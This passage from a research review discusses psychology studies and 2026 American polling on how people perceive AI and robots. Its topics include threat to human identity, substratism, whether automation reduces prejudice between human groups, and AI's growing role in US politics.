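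Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute film, made to look like a documentary, about a new generation of robots. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair and skin built to look like the engineer who made it, or Nao, the small humanoid that Fraune used. Some versions claimed that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess, while others claimed only that the robots could do these tasks.

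Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened humans, from 1 to 7, and how much they supported robotics research, from 1 to 10.

| Robot and claim about its ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Nao, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
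| Nao, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Yogeeswaran and colleagues found that participants felt more threatened by a robot only when it both looked very human and could outperform humans. Worry about jobs alone would not fully explain this, since a robot that does people's work better is a competitor whatever it looks like. The researchers suggest that people assume a less humanlike robot is a machine under human control. The result also fits research on human groups, in which people can feel threatened by an outgroup that resembles their own too closely.

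However, the experiment used only two robots, which differ in more than how human they look. People may find an android creepy for reasons unrelated to groups. Participants who perceived one kind of threat also tended to perceive the other (a correlation of 0.65), so the two are hard to tell apart. Realistic threat was more closely linked to opposing robotics research (−0.45) than identity threat was (−0.30).

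Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, found that people expected androids, the most human-looking robots, to do the most damage to humans, followed by humanoids and then mechanical-looking robots. The perceived threat to the distinction between humans and robots statistically explained why people expected more damage from androids, but beliefs about the robots' minds did not.

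A machine's independence also affects how people react to it. In a later experiment, reported in *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots described either as able to disregard human commands or as only able to follow them. Participants who saw the robots that could supposedly disobey perceived more of both threats, felt more negative about robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped to explain the negative feelings and the opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. A machine that can ignore orders could plausibly endanger anyone near it, so this kind of fear need not be a prejudice.

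People can feel threatened by an AI and still care about its welfare. In four experiments with 2,702 people, Anthis and co-authors (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as autonomous raised perceived threat more, while describing it as sentient raised moral concern more. The fear that AI is dangerous and the view that it doesn't matter morally therefore seem to have partly different causes, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

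### Does generative AI threaten human identity?

Millions of people have seen AI produce text, pictures and films. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all of them Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. They told some that an AI had made it and others that a professional video maker had. In half the cases, both groups saw the same flawless clip. In the rest, the ball passed impossibly through the rim in the version attributed to AI, while the version attributed to the professional was shaky and pixelated.

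People who believed they had watched an AI's work reported more negative emotions (2.65 versus 1.88 on a 7-point scale) and more identity threat (4.20 versus 3.53). The faults made no significant difference. The supposed maker did not significantly affect realistic threat, plans to use AI, or intergroup anxiety (nervousness about dealing with members of another group).

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the word "AI" can trigger identity threat when nothing material is at stake. All the threat questions were about AI, but only some participants had just been asked how it felt to know that an AI had made the video. The others had been thinking about a video maker. The reminder of AI may explain the difference, and a score of 2.65 indicates only mild emotion. Gabbiadini and colleagues also excluded 37 people who did not correctly identify who had supposedly made the video,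 which could have made the groups less comparable.

Gabbiadini and colleagues write in their discussion that people who saw AI-made content were less inclined to use AI afterwards, but their direct comparison found no such difference. They did find that people with stronger negative emotions were more anxious about AI, and that anxious people were less inclined to use it. They also question whether AI is an outgroup in the usual sense, because AI systems have no shared history or collective identity.

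Identity threat need not make people hostile. Tajfel and Turner described another response, which they called social creativity, in which a group that compares badly with another changes the basis of the comparison. For example, a team that keeps losing can pride itself on its sportsmanship. Xu and colleagues looked for this response in three experiments with 920 people on a Chinese survey platform, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025). They expected people to see agency as less important to being human once robots seemed to have it.

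In the first experiment, some of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the rest read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

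In the second experiment, 350 people also rated how much they agreed that the line between humans and machines was blurring. Those who had read about capable robots agreed more (5.10 against 4.09 on a 7-point scale), which helped to explain why they rated agency as less essential to humans. Reading about capable robots did not change ratings of emotions, desires and other kinds of experience. In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues directly manipulated the sense that the line was blurring, and concluded that it caused the effect.

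The scale makes the result ambiguous. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may move her answer towards the robot end because planning now seems essential to robots, even though she values it in humans as much as before. If Xu and colleagues are right, though, people protect their sense of being special by placing more weight on feelings, which they think machines lack, and this would give them a motive to keep believing that machines have no feelings.

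Some opposition to AI may have little to do with threat. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The paper attributes this to moral intuition. People can be wrong about what would change their minds, but if these opponents are right, reassuring them about the risks would do little to reduce their opposition.

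### Substratism

People also give AI systems little moral weight, even when the systems are described as indistinguishable from humans. *Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to substratism, a bias that gives AI systems less moral weight because they are not made of biological material. The term is modeled on "racism" and "speciesism".

Researchers developed a questionnaire to measure substratism in five studies with 2,129 people. All five were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. In the first study, they cut a large pool of statements to eight. The answers fitted a single underlying attitude, so one score per person is enough. The second and third studies confirmed this with new participants and compared their scores with their other views. Substratism was correlated with how threatening people found AI and with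 how much they interacted with it. The correlation with threat could arise because people discount the interests of something they fear, or because people who think machines don't matter are quicker to see them as dangerous.

In the last two studies, people with higher scores were more likely to put humans and animals ahead of AI systems in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity. Scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. The dilemmas are a fairly easy test, because someone who has just agreed that AI systems matter less is only being consistent in saving the human. The charity choices are less similar to the questionnaire items, so they are better evidence that the scale measures something that affects behaviour.

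*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* reports an earlier survey of 300 Americans by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. The survey also found that substratism was among the strongest predictors of how much moral consideration people gave AI systems, along with positive emotions towards AI, being a science fiction fan, and techno-animism, roughly the belief that technology can have a spirit. It measured realistic and identity threat too, but neither was among the strongest predictors.

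People who dislike one human outgroup are more likely to dislike others. But Ladak and colleagues found that substratism correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their usual causes, so it is probably not just another form of general hostility to outsiders. The correlations may be weak partly because people hide racism and sexism in surveys but see no need to hide a low opinion of machines.

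Loyalty to humanity also doesn't easily explain substratism, because people who score high on it put animals ahead of AI systems too. They may feel some kinship with all living things, or they may believe that animals can suffer and computers can't.

### A bias or a belief about feelings?

Someone who gives a chatbot no moral weight because she thinks it feels nothing is making a factual judgment, which may be wrong. She would also give no moral weight to a biological object that felt nothing, such as a fingernail. She is biased against what the chatbot is made of only if she would still discount its suffering after accepting that the suffering was real.

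One way to separate the two is to tell people that the minds are identical. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the substratism studies. By her account, participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same thoughts, memories and capacity for pain as the originals. When they had to choose, they preferred to protect one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones, and one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs. The paper's abstract mentions the dilemmas but not these figures, so the ratio rests on her account.

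Even a ratio that large would not prove bias, because an unbiased participant could make the same choice as a biased one. An unbiased participant might care equally about every being that feels, but doubt what the researchers told her and think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a digital copy feels anything. On average, she would expect one of 1,000 copies to feel, so together they would matter as much to her as one human. A biased participant who thinks the chance is one half would expect 500 of the 1,000 to feel, and would reach the same ratio if he valued each of those 500 at a five-hundredth of a human.

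Participants do seem to doubt such descriptions. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people a picture of a woman who supposedly worked in a health shop, and told half of them that she was a robot of the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still rated the robot 1.72 out of 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, compared with 7.01 for the human. They were also less keen on a shop that employed the robot (5.27 against 6.83), but that gap disappeared once the researchers took into account how alive and how conscious each participant thought the worker was.

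De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological. But the description of the robot mainly covered how it looked, moved, talked and worked, and a machine could do all of that without feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness requires biology, so it is not obviously irrational to think that it does.

Changing the belief is a more direct test. In another of their experiments, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief in robot minds was 6.36 out of 10 among those who saw the first video and 3.02 among those who saw the second. The first group was also more comfortable with a shop staffed by robots (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in having a robot companion (3.50 against 1.87). So beliefs about minds cause some of the aversion. *Perceptions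 of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a similar pattern in surveys, with much more moral concern for "sentient AIs" than for AI systems in general.

The same video made robots seem a greater threat to the distinction between humans and machines (5.06 versus 4.08), but no greater a threat to jobs or safety. People felt more identity threat and more comfort at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that identity threat reliably makes people dislike an outgroup.

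Bias against AI may also come from people believing what suits them. De Freitas and colleagues told 519 people about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, where the radiation eventually killed them. A second group read that the robots wore out and died naturally, and a third read nothing about death or mines. The group that read about the mines rated the robots' ability to understand that they were being harmed at 40 out of 100, compared with 49 in the natural-death group and 47 in the third group. The difference in moral concern was larger, with ratings of 35, 49 and 51 respectively.

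A robot's job should not affect beliefs about its mind if those beliefs depend only on evidence. But a participant could have treated the job as evidence, by assuming that nobody would send robots to die in a mine unless experts were confident that the robots did not suffer. The lower ratings of the robots' understanding also explain only about a quarter to a third of the fall in moral concern, so most of the fall has some other cause.

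De Freitas and colleagues compare the result to research on meat, in which people thought kangaroos less capable of suffering when researchers described the animals as food. Meat eaters rarely hate the animals they eat. If people have the same reason for denying that machines have minds, they are more likely to exploit AI systems without guilt than to see them as enemies.

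## Do machines make people feel more united as humans?

Self-categorization theory implies that a machine's presence makes "human" a more useful category than usual, so the differences between human groups should matter less. But people who fear losing their jobs to machines may instead turn against immigrants, whom they see as rivals for the jobs that remain.

### A wider "we"

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues set out the common ingroup identity model in 1993. According to the model, people become less prejudiced when they come to think of two groups as one larger "we" instead of "us" and "them". They still favour their own group, but that group now includes the former outsiders. For example, fans of rival football clubs may get on well while watching the national team.

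The psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues measure how strongly people identify with humanity, the widest human ingroup, by asking nine questions about each of three groups: the person's community, their country and "all humans everywhere". In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) used this scale in China and subtracted each person's score for the Chinese from their score for humanity. Scores range from 9 to 45, and the average difference in their first sample was −12.8, so most people evidently felt much closer to their compatriots than to humanity as a whole.

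In a quicker measure, people see six pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity", ranging from separate to completely overlapping, and choose the pair that fits them best. People who identify strongly with humanity tend to be less ethnocentric and to care more about global poverty and human rights. Neither measure covers attitudes to machines, so a high score does not imply a low opinion of them.

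### Six studies of robot workers

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested whether thinking about robots makes people more tolerant of human outgroups. The paper reports 3,312 participants in six studies, but the samples it describes add up to 3,022.

In the first study, a survey of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations (a correlation of −0.18). They were also less likely to refuse such people as neighbours (−0.16) and less prejudiced against immigrants (−0.25). Before adjusting for age, gender and political views, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from their other answers. This corrects for people who give high ratings to everything, but it also helps create a negative correlation,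 because anyone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

In the second study, 323 people read one of two news articles. "Robots: Here to Stay?" described robots taking more and more human jobs, and "Robots: Just a Fad?" described this trend as largely a myth. People who read the first article were slightly less prejudiced on all three measures.

| Measure | "Here to Stay?" | "Just a Fad?" | Effect size (d) | p-value |
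|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four outgroups that made them anxious | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| Number of four outgroups they would not live near | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| Prejudice against immigrants (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

These p-values are weak evidence. If the articles had no effect, about 1 experiment in 100 would give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. Jackson and colleagues planned for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. If the effect were that size, about 3 experiments in 100 would give a p-value in that range, so a result like theirs is only about three times as likely with such an effect as with none. If the true effect is as small as the one they found, an identical experiment would have only about an even chance of giving a p-value below 0.05.

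People who were prejudiced on one measure also tended to be prejudiced on the others, so the three measures are not independent tests. A common correction for testing three measures would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and none of the results would be significant.

The experiment also had no neutral control group. Both articles were about robots, so the difference might have arisen because the reassuring article increased prejudice rather than because the alarming one reduced it.

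The third study had a proper control group and stronger results. Jackson and colleagues asked 599 people to rate, from 1 to 100, how they would feel about members of the same four outgroups as a child's spouse, a manager, a politician, a doctor or a military commander. Half the participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human outgroups 7.7 points higher on average than the other half did (p < 0.001). They may have found the outgroups more acceptable only by comparison with a robot, rather than because they felt more united with other humans.

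In the fourth study, 729 people imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its workers. For some participants all the workers were human, while for others about a quarter were robots. The table shows how much less minority workers received on average than white workers.

| Who received less | Humans only | Humans and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Black workers | $4.67 | $1.29 |
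| Asian workers | $2.58 | $1.18 |
| Both, when the treasurer was white | $4.37 | $1.50 |

The presence of robots significantly reduced the gap for Black workers (p = 0.02) and among white treasurers (p = 0.04), but not for Asian workers (p = 0.32). Even without robots, the gaps were small compared with the $100 everyone would have received in an equal split, and the money was imaginary.

### Does a shared human identity explain it?

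The last two studies tested whether robots reduce prejudice by making people identify with humanity, which Jackson and colleagues call panhumanism. In the fifth study, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted themselves and 12 groups, such as Muslims, gay people and left-wing extremists, into two boxes. On average, those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box than the others did.

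Each extra group was associated with 0.12 points less anxiety about outgroups on a 7-point scale. Multiplying the two figures suggests that writing about robots reduced anxiety by 0.12 points through panhumanism. But overall, people who wrote about robots were no less anxious about outgroups than the others (they scored 0.05 points higher, p = 0.73), and no less prejudiced on the other two measures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the sorting task may have distracted people from the essay. The calculation would be weak evidence anyway, because putting Muslims and immigrants in your own box is close to saying that you aren't prejudiced against them.

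The sixth study used the overlapping circles with 607 Americans, including many Black and Hispanic people. Some participants read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking jobs and running for office. They identified more with humanity than those who had not read this, and rated human outgroups 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale (p = 0.003). The effect was similar for white, Black and Hispanic participants. But in the same text, the researchers also asked these readers to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which may have suggested the desired answer.

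By Jackson and colleagues' own figures, panhumanism accounts for only about 2 of the 5.2 points, although they concluded that it fully explained the effect. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but that does not show it was zero.

The pooled studies showed an average reduction in prejudice of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). The third and sixth studies are the best evidence for this reduction, but both measured people's views immediately after they read about robots or rated them.

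Nobody seems to have published an exact replication. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) comes closest. One of its eight studies adapted the news articles for 400 people on a Chinese survey platform. Each participant named someone from their ingroup or an outgroup and rated how important it was to help that person. People who read that robots would take human jobs were less willing to help an outgroup member than those who read that robots were a fad (3.76 against 4.26, p = 0.007). Willingness to help an ingroup member did not change.

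The difference between the results for ingroup and outgroup members only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so this experiment calls for some of the same caution as the original. It also emphasised danger more than the original did, and measured helpfulness rather than prejudice. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had 270 people write about robots either threatening humans or assisting them. Those who wrote about threats were less helpful. The researchers measured identification with humanity using the circles, but found no significant evidence that it explained the effect. Anxiety about humanity's future was a better explanation.

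### Blaming immigrants for automation

Larger studies link worry about automation to hostility towards immigrants. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. In seven of them, which used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, this held after accounting for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work abroad.

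This contradicts the correlation in Jackson and colleagues' survey of 181 people. The questions differed, and a person can think automation is bad for workers without feeling anxious about robots. But the evidence against the correlation covers many more people over three decades, so it is a better guide to how the two attitudes are related.

In another experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, participants decided what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. They chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants when the company was automating work than when it was restructuring. People may therefore protect those they see as part of their own group when automation makes jobs scarce, even if they do not blame immigrants for the shortage.

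Evidence from elections is less direct. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 presidential election in areas where the use of robots had grown more. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if robot use had not increased in the years just before the vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to robots increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. But people vote for such candidates for many reasons, so neither result shows that robots made anyone more hostile to immigrants.

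### When do machines unite people?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this conflicting evidence and add their own. Across 37 countries over 42 years, prejudice increased more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest two conditions that might determine which effect occurs.

One possible factor is whether people think of the machines as beings. A humanoid robot in a factory may seem like a member of another group, which makes humans look alike by comparison. A self-checkout till is more likely to seem like equipment that reduces the number of jobs, so people may compete harder with each other for the jobs that remain. Language models could fit either description, since the same model may talk to one person as a companion and process another person's invoices in the background.

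The other condition is that people know machines are taking the jobs. If they don't, they may blame foreigners. Research partly supports this. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour restrictions on immigration. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) found that people in six advanced economies who had lost out from automation wrongly blamed migrants for their material worries.

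However, telling people the cause does not seem to be enough. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs did not change people's views on immigration or trade. In the layoff experiment, too, participants laid off more immigrants even though they knew that automation was the reason for the job losses.

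Humanlike machines may not bring people together either. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when an AI seems to have social and emotional abilities, people may come to see other humans as less human. They call this assimilation. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, their five main experiments covered humanoid robots and customer service chatbots. Jackson and colleagues' theory depends on people noticing how machines differ from humans, which may become harder as language models improve.

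### Familiarity with AI

Wang and Peng surveyed people about AI rather than about robots taking jobs. They distinguished exposure (using simple AI products) from experience (using AI in ways that require some understanding of how it works). Among 806 Chinese adults, people with more experience identified more with humanity relative to their country (a correlation of 0.30), but the correlation with exposure was not significant (0.06). In a later survey of 981 people, the link with experience remained after the researchers allowed for education, travel abroad and the belief that AI would replace almost all jobs. People with more exposure identified slightly less with humanity, other things being equal.

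Wang and Peng think that people who understand AI are more likely to see it as an outgroup, which makes them more conscious of being human. But they measured how humanlike AI seemed to participants and how close it seemed to human ability, not whether participants saw it as an outgroup. A person who thinks AI is humanlike might just as easily feel some kinship with it.

In a third sample of 177 people, the correlation was much stronger among Americans (0.71) than among Chinese participants (0.36). This time Wang and Peng did not subtract the national score, so people who choose high numbers for every question could have inflated both correlations. The first survey dates from 2020, before language models were in wide use. None of the research shows that experience with AI causes people to identify with humanity.

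### Who is left outside?

In their commentary *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), Jackson, Gray and Castelo compare the effect of robots to the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth unite against an alien attack. They think humans will always separate "us" from "them", but are flexible about who belongs in each group. People who become kinder to human outsiders because they share a species may therefore become more likely to see machines as "them".

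None of these studies measured whether people became more hostile to machines as they felt closer to other humans. Jackson and colleagues asked participants to rate a robot in one experiment and let them pay robots in another, but they do not give the robots' ratings or payments in the article. Those figures could not show whether hostility had risen anyway, because the control groups did not rate or pay robots. Wang and Peng found that people who expected AI to take almost all jobs identified somewhat more with humanity, but people can expect that without wishing AI harm.

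Brewer's evidence from East Africa suggests that people can value their own group highly without keeping their distance from outsiders, so people may be able to unite as humans without becoming hostile to machines. Hostility is more likely if they unite because they feel threatened. Some of Jackson and colleagues' experiments described robots taking human jobs, but the questionnaire and the bonus game reduced bias between human groups without presenting robots as a danger. If those results hold up, a "pro-human" campaign could bring people together without portraying machines as enemies.

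## Are people dividing over AI, and who is on each side?

"Pro-human" campaigns already exist in the United States, where AI became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. These campaigns have many potential supporters, because more Americans dislike AI than like it. But people can dislike a technology without splitting into camps, and if camps do form, they may be two groups of people who disagree about AI rather than humans on one side and AI systems on the other.

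### What the polls find

In October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Only 2 per cent called it extremely good, while 17 per cent called it extremely bad. Americans were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, with 50 per cent calling it good and 49 per cent bad.

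*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys from 2026, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The wording of the question still makes a big difference, and many people choose a middle answer if they can. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

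Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found Americans almost evenly split on AI in early October, with 46 per cent viewing it favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably. A month earlier, 42 per cent viewed it favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably.

In March, NBC News found that 26 per cent of registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent had a negative one. Angelo (2026) points out in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* that this net score of −20 was among the worst in the poll, close to the Democratic Party's −22. But 28 per cent of voters had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI, compared with 18 per cent for the Democratic Party, so opinions of AI were less settled.

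People's worries are mostly about realistic threats. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent that it would cause human extinction. The risk closest to an identity threat was people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which 62 per cent rated high. The pollsters chose the list, however, and people may have other worries. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share at 64 per cent, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

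Americans are unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* covered 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16 per cent were in South Korea. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a later survey of 37 countries, in which concern was especially widespread in rich countries. The difference between South Koreans and Americans is probably too large to be explained by a simple dislike of machines.

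### Are the political parties dividing?

In the United States, Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, reversing the gap of a few years ago. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level. A year later, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were mainly concerned.

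The Washington Times (2026) describes a poll in which Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats had become much more negative by 2026. One likely reason is that Donald Trump's administration has promoted AI. The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in September.

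The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, so it can track changes more precisely. The table gives results from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| View | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |
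| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |

Both parties moved in the same direction on all three questions, and the gaps between them did not grow. Opposition to local data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, rose by 12 percentage points among all respondents in about four months. But the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42 to 39 per cent over the same period, a change small enough to be due to chance.

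Party loyalty still strongly influences answers when a question mentions politicians. In the spring survey, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap is large for an issue on which majorities of both parties want more regulation, though Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) treats it as a sign of low polarization because the gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Many people were probably expressing their opinion of Trump and Harris, and that loyalty could divide the parties further if their leaders took opposite sides on AI.

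### Do AI's users and opponents dislike each other?

Affective polarization requires two groups that have feelings about each other. Humans and AI systems would qualify only if AI systems disliked humans in return. People who use AI and people who oppose it could already qualify, but someone can dislike AI without disliking the people who use it, and nobody seems to have asked each group to rate the other on a feeling thermometer.

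The closest evidence comes from *A Costly Co-Pilot?*, which reports four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants thought people who had used AI for a task had worse moral character, were less appealing to cooperate with and deserved their results less than people who had done it unaided. Participants' belief that AI users had made less effort accounted for these differences. Participants might think just as badly of someone who paid a friend to do the work, so the result is better evidence of a dislike of shortcuts than of hostility between camps.

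Moral conviction could make such judgements harsher, because people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong tend to be less willing to compromise. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found more moral language about AI than about genetically modified organisms or vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines reflect journalists' choices, however, and may exaggerate how strongly readers feel.

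The researchers also surveyed Americans about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. People who morally opposed one use tended to morally oppose the others, which suggests a single underlying attitude. People who moralized AI more also used it less in a later task, even when it would have benefited them. An increase of one standard deviation in moralization was associated with 42 per cent lower use. The researchers had measured some people's attitudes up to 573 days before the task, which makes it less likely that people invented a moral objection to justify not using AI. The task measured whether people avoided AI, which is different from avoiding people who use it.

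Those who moralize AI are also a minority, as the psychologist Michael Inzlicht stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). Inzlicht is impatient with them, complaining in his introduction to an earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when someone praises AI. His irritation is only an anecdote, but a survey of whether AI's defenders dislike its critics would need to measure this kind of feeling.

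### Insults for machines and their users

"Clanker", an insult for robots, comes from *Star Wars* and spread widely on social media in the summer of 2025. According to Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), people now apply it to chatbots as well. In one popular video, a man and a woman drive past a delivery robot stopped on the grass and shout "Clanker!" at it.

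The linguist Adam Aleksic says that the word "clanker" creates an outgroup and a mindset of "us" against "them". He also finds it ironic that people who say it give robots more personality than they have. People use slurs to make other people seem less than human, so someone who uses one for a robot first has to raise the robot to the level of a human.

If Aleksic is right, the insult could encourage people to think of machines as a rival group of beings rather than as equipment. But its popularity is weak evidence that people hate machines, because many of the videos are jokes about human prejudice. In one, which has over 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He coughs "clanker" into his fist while asking about the robot's intentions. In other videos, people apologise to their future robot overlords for having used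 the "c-word". It is impossible to tell from view counts how many viewers feel contempt for robots and how many enjoy the satire.

Politicians have used the word too, though not necessarily against machines as a group. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, used it to promote a bill that would let people who phone a company speak to a human. His complaint was about customer service, and many people who happily use a chatbot at work would share it.

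Some internet users have also coined insults for people who rely on AI, such as "slopper", from "slop", a word for poor AI-made content. Some AI enthusiasts call critics "Luddites" or "doomers". These words are more relevant to affective polarization than "clanker" is, because they are aimed at people, who can take offence and answer back. But without data on who uses them and how seriously, their existence is not enough to conclude that there are two hostile camps.

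### Who are the "pro-human" campaigners against?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on AI, lists it among its projects. The organisations that signed it would disagree about much else. They include Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life.

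In January the Institute for Family Studies published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them from six states. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, report that 36 per cent called AI "a big threat", 35 per cent "concerning", 21 per cent "intriguing" and 8 per cent "exciting". They also described imaginary candidates to respondents, varying the party and policy at random. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. But this policy is easy to support, and people cannot always predict what would change their vote.

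After the midterms, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy wrote that "the pro-human movement is winning" because voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*). He accused AI companies of selling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centres on communities, but made no accusations against AI systems themselves.

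The local votes on data centres support his claim. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict the centres. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives the same count across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. Such measures probably reach the ballot mainly where opposition is already strong, so the results are a poor guide to national opinion. But the polls also show that data centres are unpopular.

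The results for candidates are less clear, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress, and Gage writes that they gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules for AI, supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for regulation, those Republicans should have done better.

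Other figures from the election are also less impressive than they look:

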